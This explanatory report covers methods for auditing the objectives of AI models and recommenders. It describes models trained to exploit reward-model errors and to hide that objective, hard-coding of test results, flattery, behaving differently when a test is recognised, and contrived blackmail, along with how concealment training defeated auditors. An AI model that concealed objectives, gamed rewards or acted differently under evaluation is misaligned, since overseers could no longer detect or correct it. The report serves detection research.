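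The theorem holds even if the observer knows the environment perfectly and what the agent would do in every state. The same behaviour could come from an agent that is indifferent to everything, one that wants to do exactly what it does at each moment, or one that wants the opposite but always picks the worst action for getting it. An observer who doesn't know the reward also has no safe course of action, because whatever course it follows, some reward makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible.

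Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to rule out the three odd explanations above. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward together. They show that the lengths of all three are within a small constant of the simplest explanation's, and that reversing both the planner and the reward hardly changes the length. These results assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also argue, but do not prove, their conjecture that a sensible account of human goals and biases would be longer than the odd ones.

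Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer cannot infer what people are pursuing without some assumptions that do not come from their behaviour. This difficulty also applies to models. When GPT-4o flattered its users, it might have been pursuing approval, or it might have been pursuing helpfulness while misjudging what helps, and the same transcripts would fit both accounts.

It is easier to infer what software optimises than what a person does, because the code can provide some of the assumptions needed for the inference. If the code shows that a feed sorts posts by score, the auditor knows how the feed orders posts and only has to find out how the score is calculated. For a language model, the usual assumption is that reinforcement learning has nearly maximised the reward used in training.

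### Reconstructing a language model's reward

Under that assumption, an auditor can take the earlier formula for training with a drift penalty and run it backwards. For two answers to the same prompt and a penalty of strength λ, it gives

reward of A − reward of B = λ × [ln(odds of A against B after training) − ln(odds before training)]

In the earlier example, answer A went from 1% to about 7%. The logarithm of its odds rose by 2, from −4.6 to −2.6, which gives a reward difference of 2 if λ is 1. When λ was 0.5, A went to about 36% and the logarithm rose by 4, and multiplying by λ again gives 2. An auditor who doesn't know λ can recover the differences only up to a common scale, as with ranking weights. Rewards for different prompts cannot be compared, because the formula rescales the probabilities separately for each prompt.

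Researchers have tested this kind of reconstruction on models they had tuned with a known reward. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two very small language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then looked for a reward that scored the tuned model's non-toxic outputs above the original model's toxic ones. Bou and colleagues used a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible rewards, each with a probability, instead of a single answer. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, trained a separate network to pick out the tuned model's response when it was mixed with four from the original model, and used the network's score as the reconstructed reward.

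| Work | Models audited | Known reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Pythia, 70 and 410 million parameters | Low toxicity | Classified 84.2% and 88.5% of sentences correctly as toxic or not |
| Bou and colleagues | Llama, 1 and 8 billion | Low toxicity | Scored the tuned model's response above the original's in 75.2% and 77.3% of pairs |
| Bou and colleagues | Llama, 1 and 8 billion | Helpfulness | The same measure: 72.5% and 72.9% |
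| Beigi and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | Five different reward models | Agreed with the known reward on 83.8% to 87.8% of pairs |

The percentages measure different things, so they don't show which method is best. The strongest evidence comes from training a fresh model on the reconstructed reward. Beigi and colleagues did this for all five reward models. GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to the original tuned model's between 45.8% and 49.2% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good, so the reconstructions captured most of what the training had changed.

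A good fit does not identify the original reward. Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions of their reconstructed reward, and eight that classified text about equally well gave very different scores. Some penalised toxic sentences heavily, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. The authors regard this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task, but it is a problem for an auditor who has to determine which one the model was trained on.

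The Bayesian method is an improvement because it shows the ambiguity. Bou and colleagues fed in the data over five rounds, and the range of plausible rewards shrank greatly. A model they trained on the reward inferred after the first round avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent text.

A narrower range does not guarantee a more accurate answer. With the smaller Llama model, processing the data in rounds gave a far narrower range than processing them all at once, but accuracy on pairs was slightly lower, at 75.2% against 76.0%. The method considers only rewards that are weighted sums of a fixed set of text features. If the true reward is not of that form, the method can assign high confidence to the wrong one.

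A reconstructed reward can also have high average accuracy and still miss the objective an auditor is looking for. OpenAI's Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses. A reconstruction that was wrong about all of those responses and right about the rest would be 97.5% accurate, but it would miss the goblin mentions. Beigi and colleagues can break a reconstructed reward into features and flag the suspicious ones, but this step needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the fault, so someone must already have noticed it.

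These methods also need responses from the model as it was before the training in question, which outsiders usually can't get for a commercial chatbot. If the company combined reinforcement learning with other changes between the two versions, the reconstructed reward reflects their joint effect, not any single signal in the training configuration.

### What audits of platforms measure

Most outside audits of recommenders collect what the system shows and measure its effects, rather than trying to recover a formula. Researchers may scrape public pages, gather the feeds of volunteers, or run "sock puppets", which are accounts controlled by a script. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one, a study of news apps, had inspected source code. They argue that audits of outputs can show how a system behaves but not why.

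Li and Gao survey the main findings for X. One study found that its timeline amplified right-leaning political content, and another found that it amplified emotionally charged and toxic posts. Milli and colleagues (2025) found that it amplifies divisive content that users say they do not want. This result matters for judging X's stated purpose because it distinguishes what people respond to from what they would choose, but several different objectives could have produced it.

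Comparing an angry post and a calm one under two invented formulas shows why. The angry post has a 0.05 chance of a like and a 0.04 chance of a reply. For the calm post, the chances are 0.20 and 0.01.

| Formula | Angry post | Calm post |
|---|---|---|
| Like 0.5, reply 5 | 0.025 + 0.20 = 0.225 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 |
| Like 0.5, reply 0, bonus of 0.1 for anger | 0.025 + 0.10 = 0.125 | 0.10 |

Both formulas put the angry post first, so an audit that counted angry posts would find amplification with either one. Under the first formula, the company could truthfully say that nobody had chosen to promote anger. Auditors could tell the formulas apart by looking at angry posts that hardly anyone replies to, which only the second formula would favour. They would need the predictions, or good estimates of them, to find such posts.

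Sock puppets let researchers control an account's behaviour, which they can't do with volunteers' feeds, but the results are still easy to misread. If one group of puppets likes many posts and an otherwise identical group likes few, a system like Instagram's would predict a higher chance of a like on nearly every post for the first group, so likes would play a larger part in those accounts' feeds. A researcher could mistake this for a personalised ranking weight, even though the system used the same formula for both groups.

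Field experiments change the feeds of real people. Li and Gao describe one that switched Facebook and Instagram users to a feed with the newest posts first during the 2020 US election. It measured the combined effect of everything the ranking does. Another experiment reduced the amount of content that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources and found no measurable change in their attitudes. This is evidence about people's opinions rather than the platform's aims, because a feed built entirely to maximise time spent could still leave political attitudes unchanged.

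As Li and Gao note, neither kind of study can change one component inside the algorithm, but companies can. For six terms in Instagram's formula, Chen and colleagues gave groups of live users a feed with the raw prediction, with the credit for beating a baseline, with both or with neither. Having both was significantly better than having just one in 17 of 26 comparisons on Meta's metrics, and significantly worse in one. Such a test can show which part of the formula caused an effect. An auditor who could ask a platform to run one and choose which outcomes to measure would learn much more about the formula than from watching the finished feed.

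### Written reasoning as a trace

Many language models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and logs may keep this text. An auditor can treat it as a direct statement of what the model was trying to do only after establishing that it is faithful, meaning that it mentions what actually influenced the answer.

The basic test is to add a known influence and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. The auditor asks the same questions with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If 100 of 1,000 answers match the hinted option without the hint and 400 match it with the hint, the hint accounts for about 300 answers. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 90 of those, the mention rate is 30%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions would give 9%, but that would count questions where the hint had no effect as concealment.

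The same design would work for the sponsored recommendations discussed earlier. An auditor with access to the system prompt could add an instruction favouring one airline to a random half of conversations, then count how often the recommendation changed and how often the reasoning mentioned the instruction. A mention would be a useful lead, but the lack of one would be little evidence that the instruction had no effect, unless the model was already known to mention that kind of influence at a high rate. A rate measured for one model or one kind of hint may not hold for another.

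Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. If developers reward reasoning that reads well to a reviewer, the model may learn to leave out considerations the reviewer would dislike, even though they still influence its answers.

Even perfectly faithful reasoning would describe what influenced one answer, not the reward that shaped the model. Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters without necessarily giving it any record of the reward signals. A model asked to explain a goblin metaphor might correctly report that the metaphor suited a playful tone, but have no information about a reward signal that had favoured goblins.

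## Searching the trained model for an objective the records omit

An auditor who has a model's parameters can calculate how likely the model is to give any particular answer, examine the numbers it computes while producing that answer, and compare the model with earlier checkpoints. The auditor therefore does not have to rely on what the model writes about itself. If the company also provides the training data, the auditor can search it for the source of a behaviour.

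### The reward implied by two checkpoints

An auditor with the checkpoints from before and after training can use the earlier formula to reconstruct a reward. For two answers to the same prompt, the gap in reward is the penalty strength λ times the difference in ln(probability after training ÷ probability before). Suppose training made answer A about 163,000 times as likely and answer B about 7 times as likely, so the logarithms are 12 and 2. If λ is 0.1, the implied reward for A is higher by 0.1 × (12 − 2) = 1.0.

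An auditor with both checkpoints can calculate a ratio of 163,000 exactly, but could not measure it by collecting long answers, because a model rarely writes the same long answer twice. Each checkpoint gives a probability for every token, and the log-probability of the whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The auditor can write two versions of an answer, one with a goblin metaphor and one without, and calculate which one training favoured, even if the model has never produced either.

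The formula assumes that training reached its ideal result. If the run stopped when the two logarithms were only 5 apart, the auditor would infer a gap of 0.5, half the real one. The formula also assumes that the penalty measured drift from the auditor's checkpoint throughout training. If the developers switched halfway through to measuring drift from the current model, and training reached the ideal result both times, each half would produce the full shift and the auditor would infer a gap of 2.0, twice the real one. If they used no penalty, the formula does not apply.

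The formula also assumes, less obviously, that training rewarded every change in the model. Once goblin metaphors had spread beyond OpenAI's Nerdy personality, for instance, the formula would infer a reward for them in ordinary conversations, where no training signal rewarded them. That inference would mislead an auditor trying to reconstruct the training configuration, but it would help one trying to learn what the product is in effect optimised for.

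The auditor also has to choose which answers to compare, so the method depends on someone suspecting the behaviour first, as OpenAI's search for goblins did.

### A planted objective and four teams

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic that tested whether auditors could discover a model's objective without being told what to look for. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to behave in whatever ways it had learned that reward models score highly, even when users would not want it to.

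The researchers began by inventing 52 errors that reward models might make. These included favouring recipes that contain chocolate, preferring Python code with unidiomatic variable names, and marking down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They then had a language model write articles, company memos and paper abstracts that treated the errors as real, often citing a fictional Oxford study, and trained Claude on these documents as if they were ordinary text.

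The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that made those errors. They held out the other five and removed examples where any of them could have come up. One of the 47 errors was giving extremely low scores to answers that acknowledged reward-model errors, so the model learned not to disclose its own behaviour. The researchers reinforced this by training it on prompts designed to make it reveal the objective.

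The researchers used the held-out errors to test what the model had learned, and it began to exploit those too, although nothing had rewarded it for doing so. It also picked up new errors from text it was shown. In one test, the researchers gave it several news articles, including one about reward models' supposed preference for code blocks, and asked about a different article on solar panels. The model sometimes put its answer in a pointless code block. It did this less when the article about code blocks attributed the preference to some other group, such as mathematicians. An auditor with a perfect record of the reward would have found the 47 rewarded behaviours, but not the general objective that produced the other behaviours.

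Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. They were to explore it for about a day, then spend about two days explaining one odd behaviour, its habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. This was one of the held-out errors, so the later training data contained no examples of it. To succeed, a team had to trace the habit to reward-model errors and list more than 90% of those errors.

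| Team | Access | Result | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parameters and training data | Found the objective | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Parameters and training data | Found the objective | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Parameters and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Found the objective | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Messages to the model only | Did not find it | Over 14 | Over 70 |

The hours given for the three successful teams are the time they took to find the planted documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million text sequences they received. They could then get the rest of the list by searching the data or asking the model.

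A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output, into "features". Many features respond to a recognisable subject, which an auditor identifies by reading the training passages that activate the feature most. Team 1's only researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and examined the features active at the full stop. After almost 200, the researcher found one that responded to text about reward-model errors, and its top passages came from the planted documents.

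Team 2 started by cataloguing strange answers. It found a feature that was active when an answer went off topic, for instance to recommend a film. Similar features led it to 44 training examples in which the experimenters had accidentally left notes marked as a hidden scratchpad. The team used the same marking to get more odd behaviour from the model. It then listed its findings in a single prompt and discovered a feature for reward-model errors among the ten most active on that prompt.

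Team 3 used a technique called prefilling, in which they wrote the start of the model's answer and let the model continue it. The text they wrote was a plan for a reply, with a reminder not to mention something, and the model filled in what that something was. Some of the hundreds of continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team planned to search the training data for those terms, but first found a planted document by searching for Carlos Mendoza, a made-up name overused by the model that wrote the planted documents. Marks and colleagues think the planned search would also have succeeded.

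Team 4, a group of researchers from outside Anthropic, identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and no common cause. It learned that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, but it could not rule out that developers had trained each quirk directly. The training data would have helped rule this out. The team could also have found the answer by asking the model about the Oxford study, which prompts it to describe the errors in detail, but nobody on the team knew of the study.

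Team 1 succeeded in 90 minutes with the help of interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, but Marks and colleagues later found a simpler way to reach the same documents. They gave Team 1's sentence to a small text-search model, which ranked a planted document 20th among the training texts without using the audited model at all. The features were more useful when the search started from an actual recipe containing chocolate. Text search then returned other recipes, while the active features still included one for reward-model errors.

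Access to the training data probably mattered more than access to the parameters. Team 3 could have used the parameters but only prompted the model and searched the data. It succeeded in 10 researcher-hours, while Team 4 failed after more than 70. However, the teams differed in size and background, and four teams are too few to rank the methods with confidence.

### Trying again without the training data

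*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the experiment, warns that in practice there may be no small set of data that fully explains what is wrong with a model. A harder test is to have an auditor look for the planted objective using only the model.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such a test, with a tool that turns activations into readable text. The tool uses two modified copies of the model. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the rebuilt one, training minimises the average of

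‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Under the formula, a description therefore counts as good if it preserves enough information to recover the activations, whether or not it is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the descriptions capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

An automated auditor with this tool identified the planted objective in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the data that had implanted it, compared with under 3% with other interpretability tools. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer about 75% of the time. But most of the answers would still be wrong, and outside an experiment nobody would know which were right.

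Training a model to conceal its objective can also defeat methods that worked before. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used the same documents to plant the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Marks and colleagues had found that 11.4% of outputs revealed the objective when they asked the model to continue a plain text about an assistant's strange behaviour, and 1.2% did when they had it write the user's side of a conversation. In the replication, both rates fell to nearly zero after training against disclosure. Prefilling also failed, even when the automated questioner already knew the objective.

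The replication found one internal feature that was active when the model exploited the errors, such as by adding a country's population in brackets or recommending a film. The feature came from a ready-made sparse autoencoder, trained on neither the altered model nor the planted documents. But the feature also responds to chemistry and technology, and no blinded team tried to use it to solve the case, so it is unclear whether an auditor would have recognised it as a clue.

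Another approach is to retrain a copy of the model to be more forthcoming. *Spilling the Beans* describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully says whether its answer was correct. The researchers then gave the original and retrained models confidential side tasks, such as booking only American Airlines flights whatever the cost. When asked directly, the original model never disclosed that it had a hidden goal. The retrained model nearly always did, and it almost never reported one that didn't exist. But the tasks were in the system prompt, where an auditor with the prompt history could read them. The experiment did not test objectives learned in training.

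### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

A single planted objective can't show which auditing methods work in general, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or criticising proposed AI regulation. Each model was trained on either documents that describe its behaviour or conversations that demonstrate it, and was also trained by one of two methods not to disclose it (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

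The auditor is an agent run by another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions the target, uses whatever extra tool it has, and submits ten guesses. It succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
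| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an existing auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helper mattered because the agent used its tools badly on its own. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it. Some tools also misled the agent. Models with activations adjusted for honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent then investigated those faults.

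The agent also had trouble turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Auditors of real models face the same difficulty, because they also have to work out what a correct clue implies.

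How the researchers trained the target mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker protection against disclosure, and in 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger protection. On the latter models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or alter activations helped on the easiest group but on average made results slightly worse in every group with the stronger protection.

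Some behaviours appear only with particular users. One set of AuditBench models gave nothing but praise to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this by talking to the models, and none of the tools that use activations helped. When it had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote introductions from Anthropic researchers, so the agent knew what to test. It then succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

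These rates limit how much a clean audit can prove. Suppose an auditor starts with a 20% probability that a model has a hidden behaviour, and uses a method that never raises a false alarm. If the method finds 58% of hidden behaviours, a clean result lowers that probability to about 10%. If it finds 22%, the probability falls only to about 16%. Real methods do raise false alarms, and AuditBench doesn't measure how often, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour.

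AuditBench also sets an easier task than Marks and colleagues did. Its agent only has to name a behaviour, whereas their teams had to find the objective behind dozens of behaviours. An auditor who reports that a chatbot adds chocolate to recipes may still not know what else the same objective will lead it to do.

### Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

An auditor can compare checkpoints' activations as well as their outputs. The auditor feeds the same text to the model from before and after fine-tuning, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and studies the difference. What the two versions share cancels out, so the difference should point to what the fine-tuning added.

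Narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on one subject or habit, seems to leave traces that are easy to read in this way. Sheshadri and colleagues summarise work by Minder and colleagues (2025) in which a language-model agent studied such differences and identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. Simple interpretability techniques also recovered some content from the documents used to train certain models.

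The evidence for comparing training stages is mixed. Marks and colleagues briefly tried one such method on their planted objective and found it ineffective, though they did not study it closely enough to be confident. AuditBench did not include a comparison tool, so its results don't show whether one would have helped on the models its agent found hardest.

The auditor also needs the right earlier checkpoint, because the comparison won't reveal an unlisted objective that both versions share. For example, GPT-5.5's supervised training data contained many goblins, so a comparison that began after that stage might have missed them. For a product like Cursor's, which releases new checkpoints within hours, a behaviour could also build up in steps too small to notice between consecutive checkpoints. Comparing the current model with one from months earlier would show a larger change, but it would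 be mixed with every other change made in between.

### Whether planted objectives resemble natural ones

As far as anyone knows, nobody plants objectives in commercial models on purpose, so success at finding planted ones in all these experiments may be weak evidence about real audits. Marks and colleagues accept much of this objection. Their documents stated the objective explicitly, which probably made it easier to find in the data and to draw out of the model. They also trained the model on those documents in a separate stage, and grouped the documents together in the corpus they gave the teams. An objective that nobody planted could arise from many scattered influences, with no document that describes it.

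Evidence from Google's Gemini suggests this worry is justified. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) investigated traits that nobody had planted, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a highly contrived test. They traced both largely to the "teacher", the model whose answers Gemini had learned to imitate. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed the trait, but deleting those prompts from the training data did not. They could not identify which examples, or which features of them, passed the traits on. A search like Team 3's would have found no incriminating document.

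Screening the data in advance is not enough either. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety monitor and still make a model misaligned.

Planted objectives can also be harder to find than natural ones, because experimenters train the models to hide them. According to a summary of AuditBench by Sheshadri and colleagues, models that had learned their behaviour from documents disclosed it in response to about 51% of test prompts before this training and about 2% after the stronger form of it. Nobody had trained GPT-4o to conceal its flattery, and anyone who looked for it could see it. AuditBench's agent reliably found flattery through ordinary conversation, so a similar agent might well have caught GPT-4o's before launch.

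The newer tools have already helped researchers find the cause of one naturally occurring fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that text descriptions of the model's activations suggested it was treating the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies. The fault was conspicuous, though, so they knew which conversations to examine.

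Sheshadri and colleagues reply to the objection by varying the training. Nobody knows which of their four training combinations best resembles a future commercial model, so they sensibly recommend testing auditing tools on many kinds of target. The fall from 51.3% to 22.2% shows why an audit report should not present the success rate on one kind of planted model as the chance of finding a real objective. But all four combinations use deliberate, narrow fine-tuning, so adding more of the same sort can't show how the tools perform on an objective that emerged gradually from ordinary training.

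### What interpretability can do for an auditor now

In principle, an auditor who fully understood a model's mechanisms could identify its objectives without first guessing at behaviours. That understanding used to be the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. A complete account of how a model works has proved hard to produce, whereas translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic uses such tools in its production monitoring but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

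One reason for the change is that models' outputs may be becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An auditor who reads only transcripts is therefore likely to learn less from newer models.

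A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Anthropic found signs in Claude's activations that it was treating 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, as an evaluation. The same signs appeared in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, an audit based on artificial prompts will miss how it behaves in use.

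Descriptions of activations can be false. One wrongly stated that a text contained a phrase about a white jacket. Anyone can catch that error by rereading the text, but rereading can't settle whether a model is trying to please a reward model. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other means. The method also takes too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript, because describing each activation takes hundreds of tokens.

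One way to confirm a reading is to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. When Claude was writing a couplet, the descriptions suggested that it had already chosen "rabbit" as the final rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. In about half of the attempts, the rhyme changed to fit the new description. Marks and colleagues tested their planted objective in a similar way. They strengthened and weakened the features for reward-model errors and found that these features affected the odd behaviours. However, strengthening the feature made some of the behaviours less likely, and they could not explain why.

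## Checking that the documented model is the one that ran

An auditor who searches a checkpoint for hidden objectives assumes that the company serves the same checkpoint to the public. This assumption can be false even when every document about the model is accurate, because the company may be running a different version, a compressed copy or a program with some of its checks switched off.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from iPhones and Macs on remote servers, is a small example of a running system that seems to have differed from its published code and announcements. Apple has published part of the source code, including a step that verifies the signature on a login token. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) tested the live service and found that it did not appear to perform this check. It also found that the service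 used the same model from December 2025 to early March 2026, although Apple had announced a new one in January.

### A leaderboard score for a different model

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone can download. Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on people's preferences between pairs of answers. It accurately attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version it had released.

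In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena later said that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The two versions therefore differed in what they were optimised for, which is what an auditor of objectives wants to know. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons and ranked second, or fifth after LMArena adjusted for style. The released version ranked 32nd.

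Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that Meta had trained on test sets and blamed uneven quality on early problems at the services running the model. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that results were "fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

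Meta also had many versions to choose from. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 private Meta models on LMArena's overall leaderboard and 16 more on its vision leaderboard. By the earlier calculation, the best of 27 versions would on average score about 2 standard deviations above the mean, even if Meta had not tuned any of them for the leaderboard.

### Comparing answers from outside

The cheapest check needs only a service's answers and a trusted copy of the model it claims to run. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to both and ask whether the two sets of answers could come from one distribution. For any two answers to a prompt, they count the positions at which the text matches. The distance between the service and the reference is

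D = average matches within the reference + average matches within the service − 2 × average matches between them

Suppose each answer is one word, and the reference model returns "red" half the time and "blue" half the time, while the service returns "red" 90% of the time and "blue" 10%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.50, two service answers with probability 0.82, and one of each with probability 0.50. D is then 0.50 + 0.82 − 1.00 = 0.32, whereas identical models would give 0 on average. To see whether chance could explain the result, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate D each time.

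The test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference, here with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test also detected a fine-tuned copy more than half the time after only 42 steps of fine-tuning. It always detected a swap between unrelated models, but its power was about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family. It was much weaker at telling 32-bit from 16-bit versions of the same model.

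Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 per audit. They flagged 11 because the outputs differed from those of Meta's released models; chance alone would explain fewer than one flag. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. A flag doesn't show whether the provider compressed the model, changed its settings or replaced it.

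A provider can evade such tests in several ways. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the same kind of test detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, often little above its false-alarm rate. Mixing genuine and substitute answers weakens the test further. A provider can also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, so an auditor needs fresh prompts that look like ordinary use. Asking the model to identify itself is unreliable, because the provider can use a system prompt to make it give another name, and models can rarely state their own size or level of compression correctly.

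Honest providers cause trouble too. They choose different sampling settings and default system prompts, so a test that allows for only one configuration may accuse them wrongly. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with this by measuring how surprising each answer is to the claimed model:

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) ÷ standard deviation

The surprisal of a token is −ln of the probability the claimed model gives it. An answer's z-score is the number of standard deviations its total surprisal lies above the average for the model's own choices. If the total is 135, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 10, then z is 3.5. The method first finds the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, that best centres the z-scores for the whole batch. It then counts the answers with z above 3 and compares that count with what a range of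 legitimate configurations would produce.

With 200 requests, the method raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated audits of any of 26 honest services. When the substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. With the same allowance for honest variation, neither an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test nor the test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) had any power in the two main short-answer settings. The second test checks where a service's answer ranks among answers from a local copy.

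The new method still struggles to detect substitutes closely related to the documented model. In one setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. The method never detected the substitute when it supplied 10% of answers, and had only 7% power when it supplied 25%. The method also treats a default system prompt as legitimate variation. This is a problem for an audit of objectives, because the method might also accept a system prompt that favours a sponsor's flights.

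For closed models such as GPT or Claude, outsiders have no local copy to compare with, so *KBF* (2026) uses the developer's official service as the reference and asks questions near the edge of what the model knows. It caught all 155 substitutions in its tests and wrongly rejected none of 16 genuine services. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) asks for random numbers or strings, whose patterns differ characteristically between models, and estimates what share of requests goes to a substitute. Both methods can expose a dishonest reseller, but they can't show that the official service matches its own documentation, because they use that service as the standard of comparison.

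Resellers matter to auditors because researchers may have used one to access the model they studied. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial services in the code of 187 academic papers. They tested the fingerprints of 24 models sold by three of these services, and 11 failed. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. A fingerprint match is evidence of a model's identity but doesn't prove it, and a service that passes one week may serve a different model the next.

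Repeated checks cost less if the service reveals its token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requests a single token of output each time and compares average log-probabilities over time. The test can detect one step of fine-tuning and costs a thousandth as much as earlier methods. An auditor who has finished examining a model could use it to check whether the company then changes the model, but many services do not reveal these probabilities.

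### Hashes, builds and secure hardware

A company that cooperates can offer stronger evidence than samples. The simplest is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single parameter in a checkpoint changes its hash, so an auditor can confirm that two copies are identical by comparing their hashes instead of billions of parameters. But if the company computes the hash on its own server and reports the result, the auditor still has to trust the company that the hashed file is the one in use.

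Auditors also need to check that the program a machine runs was built from the source code people read. A signature on the program shows who approved it, but not what source it came from. If the build is reproducible, anyone can check the source by compiling the published code, which produces exactly the same program, with the same hash. Apple publishes the programs its Private Cloud Compute servers run, but Dittmar and colleagues note that outsiders cannot reproduce the builds. They had to reverse-engineer compiled programs on the user's device and experiment with the live service.

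Attestation connects the program to the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips (GPUs):

1. The processor starts a virtual machine in encrypted memory that the server's owner cannot read or alter.
2. The hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
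3. The GPU produces a signed report of its own.
4. The user's device or an auditor checks both reports against the expected values before trusting the machine.

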